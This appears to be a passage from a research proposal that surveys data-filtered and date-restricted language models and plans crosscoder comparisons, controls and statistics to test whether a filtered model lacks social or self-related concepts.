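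Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which would suit chemistry papers that are technical except for a sentence about a colleague. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

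In one version of the filtering, the unwanted tokens stayed visible but the model was not trained to predict them. Rathi and Radford point out that such a model might still learn to represent these tokens as context, so a study of missing concepts should use their other version, which replaces the tokens with a placeholder. They also recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents, so a few stray sentences about people might teach a restricted model something. The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on two medical exams, but they learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. They could apparently still tell medical questions from others, so failing an exam on a subject is poor evidence that a model has no concept of it.

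A model's training data can also be restricted by date. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For controlled comparisons, the developers also released a twin, described in talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same amount of modern web text. The pair can't be used to test whether a model lacks concepts of persons, because the older model's training text is full of people. It could be used to look for concepts of AI assistants, although the older model's training text probably mentions robots, a word that entered English in the 1920s. The base version would be better for this than the instruction-tuned version, because a language model rated the latter's answers during training and could have introduced a modern idea of what an assistant is.

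The two models also differ in general ability. According to *Introducing talkie*, the older model does worse on knowledge questions, and removing those that would be anachronistic in 1930 closes only about half the gap. A latent exclusive to the modern model might therefore represent something that both training sets contain but only the modern model learned well. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several other models trained on old text, with up to 7.2 billion parameters and cut-off years from 1875 to 1913. To use one of these, researchers would need a modern model of the same design for comparison.

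*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) offers a good way to check that a restriction on training data has worked without examining the model's internals. The researchers trained models only on Polish text written before 1918, then measured how well these and general Polish models predicted 14 modern terms and 14 period terms, each in its own sentence. Scores are in bits per byte, and a higher score means worse prediction. For the larger restricted model, modern terms scored 3.06 higher than period terms, while for a general model with 1.5 billion parameters they scored 0.13 lower. The difference between these gaps is 3.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.56 to 3.81. Some terms and sentences are harder than others for any model, and comparing the gaps cancels this out. The same calculation with social and technical terms would show whether a restricted model is especially poor at predicting social language,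 though it could be and still have the concepts.

Several existing sets of models could therefore support part of a study:

| Models | What differs | What they could test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, 13 billion parameters | Text from before 1931 or modern web text | Concepts of AI assistants | The older model is weaker in general |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Presence of most text about AI | Concepts of AI, including the model as an AI | Text about people remains |
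| Rathi and Radford, up to 1.8 billion | Presence of medical text | Whether a diff finds a known gap | The gap is not social |
| DataDecide, up to 1 billion | 25 sets of training data | How much ordinary changes in data affect a diff | The data sets are broad |
| PolyPythias, five sizes | Random seed and order of the data | Null runs | No model is restricted |

The last two are suites built for other purposes. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each dataset to find which small experiments predict the best data for larger models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes.

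For self-related concepts, the general model also needs to be checked, since it may lack them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text. The phrase is rare in a second pretraining collection and thousands of times more frequent in post-training data. A Pythia model may therefore have no concept of itself as an AI, in which case the comparison could not test whether a restricted model shares it. A base model trained on recent web text is a better choice than a chat model, since a chat model would differ from the restricted one in fine-tuning as well as data.

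### Four models and three diffs

None of the existing pairs includes a language model whose training text leaves out people, so the main study would require new models. Four would be enough for a first version, all with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training tokens:

| Model | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General | Full corpus, plus documents about 20 invented social customs | Partner in all three diffs |
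| Restricted | Filtered corpus | Main comparison |
| Second general | Same text as the general model, with another seed | Null run |
| Dosed | Filtered corpus, plus the same documents about the customs | Positive control |

An invented custom might be that neighbours end a quarrel by exchanging keys for a night. Because the researchers made it up, the restricted model can't have learned it from text that the filter missed. A shared latent for the custom is therefore a false alarm in the main diff, of the kind that quotation marks can cause, but a success in the diff with the dosed model. This check wouldn't work for real social concepts such as distress, because nobody could be certain that the filter had removed every trace of them. However, real concepts may be easier or harder to detect than invented customs.

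The diff of the two general models measures the opposite error. If 15 per cent of their social latents appear exclusive to one model, chance and the method's errors can make a social concept look exclusive that often. In the main diff, the same errors would make the restriction look more successful than it was. Researchers could get a first estimate from two PolyPythias models without new training.

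*Lost but not erased* (2026) used similar controls to look for traces of a forgotten language in speech models. Its "adoptee" models trained on one language and then on another. The upper benchmark compared models trained only on the second language from different random starting points. The lower benchmark used a model with no exposure to the first language. The researchers played 500 recordings to each model, calculated how similarly it represented every pair of recordings, and correlated these similarities between models. This method needs neither a dictionary nor shared coordinates, so adding it to the crosscoder study would take little extra work. It can show that a restricted model organises social text more like a general model than expected, but it can't identify which concept is responsible.

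Tice and colleagues also trained a filtered model with added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. This model could serve as the dosed model for concepts of AI. In the versions they describe in most detail, the added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text, or 5 billion tokens in the main stage. A filter would normally leave much less than that. If theirs had missed one in every 200 of the tokens it should have removed, about 230 million would have remained. A concept taught with 5 billion tokens is probably easier to find than one taught with the text a filter misses, so the positive control should include several smaller doses.

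The model might learn nothing from a small dose. Before concluding that the crosscoder missed a custom, the researchers would have to confirm that the dosed model learned it, for example by checking that it predicts the ending of a story about the custom better than the restricted model does.

Training each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end processors. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters on two such processors, so a small study is feasible. But they found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text. Very small models might also learn few social concepts from any corpus.

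### Text from inside, outside and at the edge of the field

Rathi and Radford tested their models on three kinds of text: medical papers, biology papers, and papers from other subjects. They used the biology papers to check for damage to knowledge close to what the filter removed. A study of a chemistry model could likewise use chemistry papers, text from the edge of the field such as accident reports and referees' comments, and text from outside it such as novels and conversations.

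Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from conversations with chatbots. Most of that text would be unlike a chemistry model's training data, so a comparison involving such a model should use more chemistry text. The researchers should also use separate texts for training the crosscoder, choosing candidate latents and testing them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided a million detector events into five sets so that they would not test a label on the same examples they had used to choose it.

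### Deciding which latents are social

Automatic descriptions are a weak basis for this decision. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) examined the strongest examples for 200 random latents from a public dictionary for Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern for 155. The published description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5 per cent of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate description. A language model can still narrow the list, but people should make the final judgement.

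Researchers need to write the rule for labeling latents before seeing any results. For instance, a latent could count as social if a person's mental state, a relationship or an exchange between speakers appears in at least 15 of 20 passages where the latent is active and at most 2 of 20 similar passages where it is inactive. A social latent could count as self-related if it activates more strongly on statements about the system producing the text than on the same statements about someone else. The passages should cover the latent's whole range of activation strengths, because the few that activate it most strongly can be misleading.

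The raters should not know which diff a latent comes from or whether it is shared, and some of the latents they see should come from the null run. They should also be able to leave a latent unlabeled. Bhatia and colleagues allowed for this when they classified latents by level of language, such as syntax or meaning. They labeled a latent only if removing it harmed predictions about one level clearly more than predictions about the others.

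Even careful raters would produce many false candidates if genuine ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 shared latents are social, and the raters recognise 90 of them but also wrongly accept 1 per cent of the 9,900 others, which is 99. Slightly more than half of the 189 candidates would then be wrong.

### How much a failed search would prove

Suppose the dosed model has learned all 20 customs and the diff finds shared latents for 14. Recall, the share of the concepts present that the method finds, is then 70 per cent. Twenty concepts are a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Keng and Sun also used for their accuracy figures, gives a plausible range:

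$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of planted concepts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p̂* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent.

The table applies this to a developer who initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the restricted model has some particular concept, and whose search then finds nothing. It assumes that the concept is as easy to find as the planted ones and that there are no false alarms:

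| Planted concepts found | 95% interval for recall | Remaining chance that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 18% to 6% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | 15% to 9% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | 6% to 0% |
| 73 of 73 | 95% to 100% | 2% to 0% |

If a method finds 14 of 20 planted concepts, its failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Planting more concepts narrows the interval around the recall estimate but doesn't increase recall, which requires a better method. To show that recall is at least 95 per cent, the method would have to find every one of about 73 planted concepts.

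A search is much better at detecting a restriction that failed broadly than one that missed a single concept. If the restricted model had five social concepts and the method had an independent 70 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about 0.2 per cent of the time. With a 48 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss all five about 4 per cent of the time. The chances would not be independent in practice, but if the search found none, a developer could still be more confident that the model lacks social concepts in general than that it lacks any particular one.

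### Follow-up tests, in order

A latent that the raters accept as social and that has a long decoder vector in the restricted model is only a candidate. The cheapest tests should come first:

1. Train the crosscoder again with other seeds and see whether the latent returns.
2. Repeat the least-squares fit on matched text, such as quotations only, to rule out a false alarm.
3. Probe the restricted model's activations by themselves and compare the accuracy with several baselines.
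4. Remove or amplify the direction in the restricted model and measure the effect on its predictions.
5. For a self-related latent, test whether it tracks this particular model.

The first test will eliminate many candidates if the dictionary is large. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8 per cent of the latents in an ordinary dictionary of 512 had a match in a dictionary trained with another seed, but only 54.5 per cent did in a dictionary of 32,768. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found only about 22,000 repeatable latents in a dictionary of a million. It studied transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so the numbers may differ for crosscoders. Finding a rare concept may still require a larger dictionary, but most of the candidates it adds could fail this test.

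Probes need baselines because they can succeed on something a model never learned. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes an image classifier trained without one of ten classes. A probe on its activations still recognised the missing class 45.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing and 98.2 per cent for a probe on a model trained with that class. Features learned from the other nine classes evidently helped the probe to partly identify the tenth.

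Even an untrained network can provide useful features. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) probed networks that classify events in particle detectors. In all 16 settings, a linear probe on a network with random parameters did better than always guessing the most common class, and this gain was larger than the further gain from training the network. The probe for distress should therefore do better on the restricted model than on an untrained copy with the same architecture, and better than a simple classifier that uses only the words. It should also do better than probes for the invented customs on the restricted model, which show how much a probe can achieve when the concept is definitely absent. Bhatia and colleagues also fit the same probe to shuffled labels as another safeguard.

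If a candidate passes the first three tests, that is good evidence that the restricted model represents the concept. The fourth test checks whether the model uses it. Removing each candidate's contribution in turn would be slow in a full search, but Bayazit and colleagues estimated such effects with integrated gradients, a faster approximation. Having no effect should not disqualify a candidate, since PolarBERT's direction output ignored most of what the model represented. A low exclusivity score should not disqualify one either, because the score is unreliable even for everyday concepts.

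The last test is the hardest to design, because a latent that seems to represent the model's uncertainty might only represent that a passage is difficult for any reader. To separate the two, researchers could train a second restricted model on the same text with a different seed and find the tokens on which one model is confident and the other is not. On these tokens, a latent for the first model's own uncertainty should track that model's confidence more closely than the second's, while a latent for difficult text should track both about equally well.
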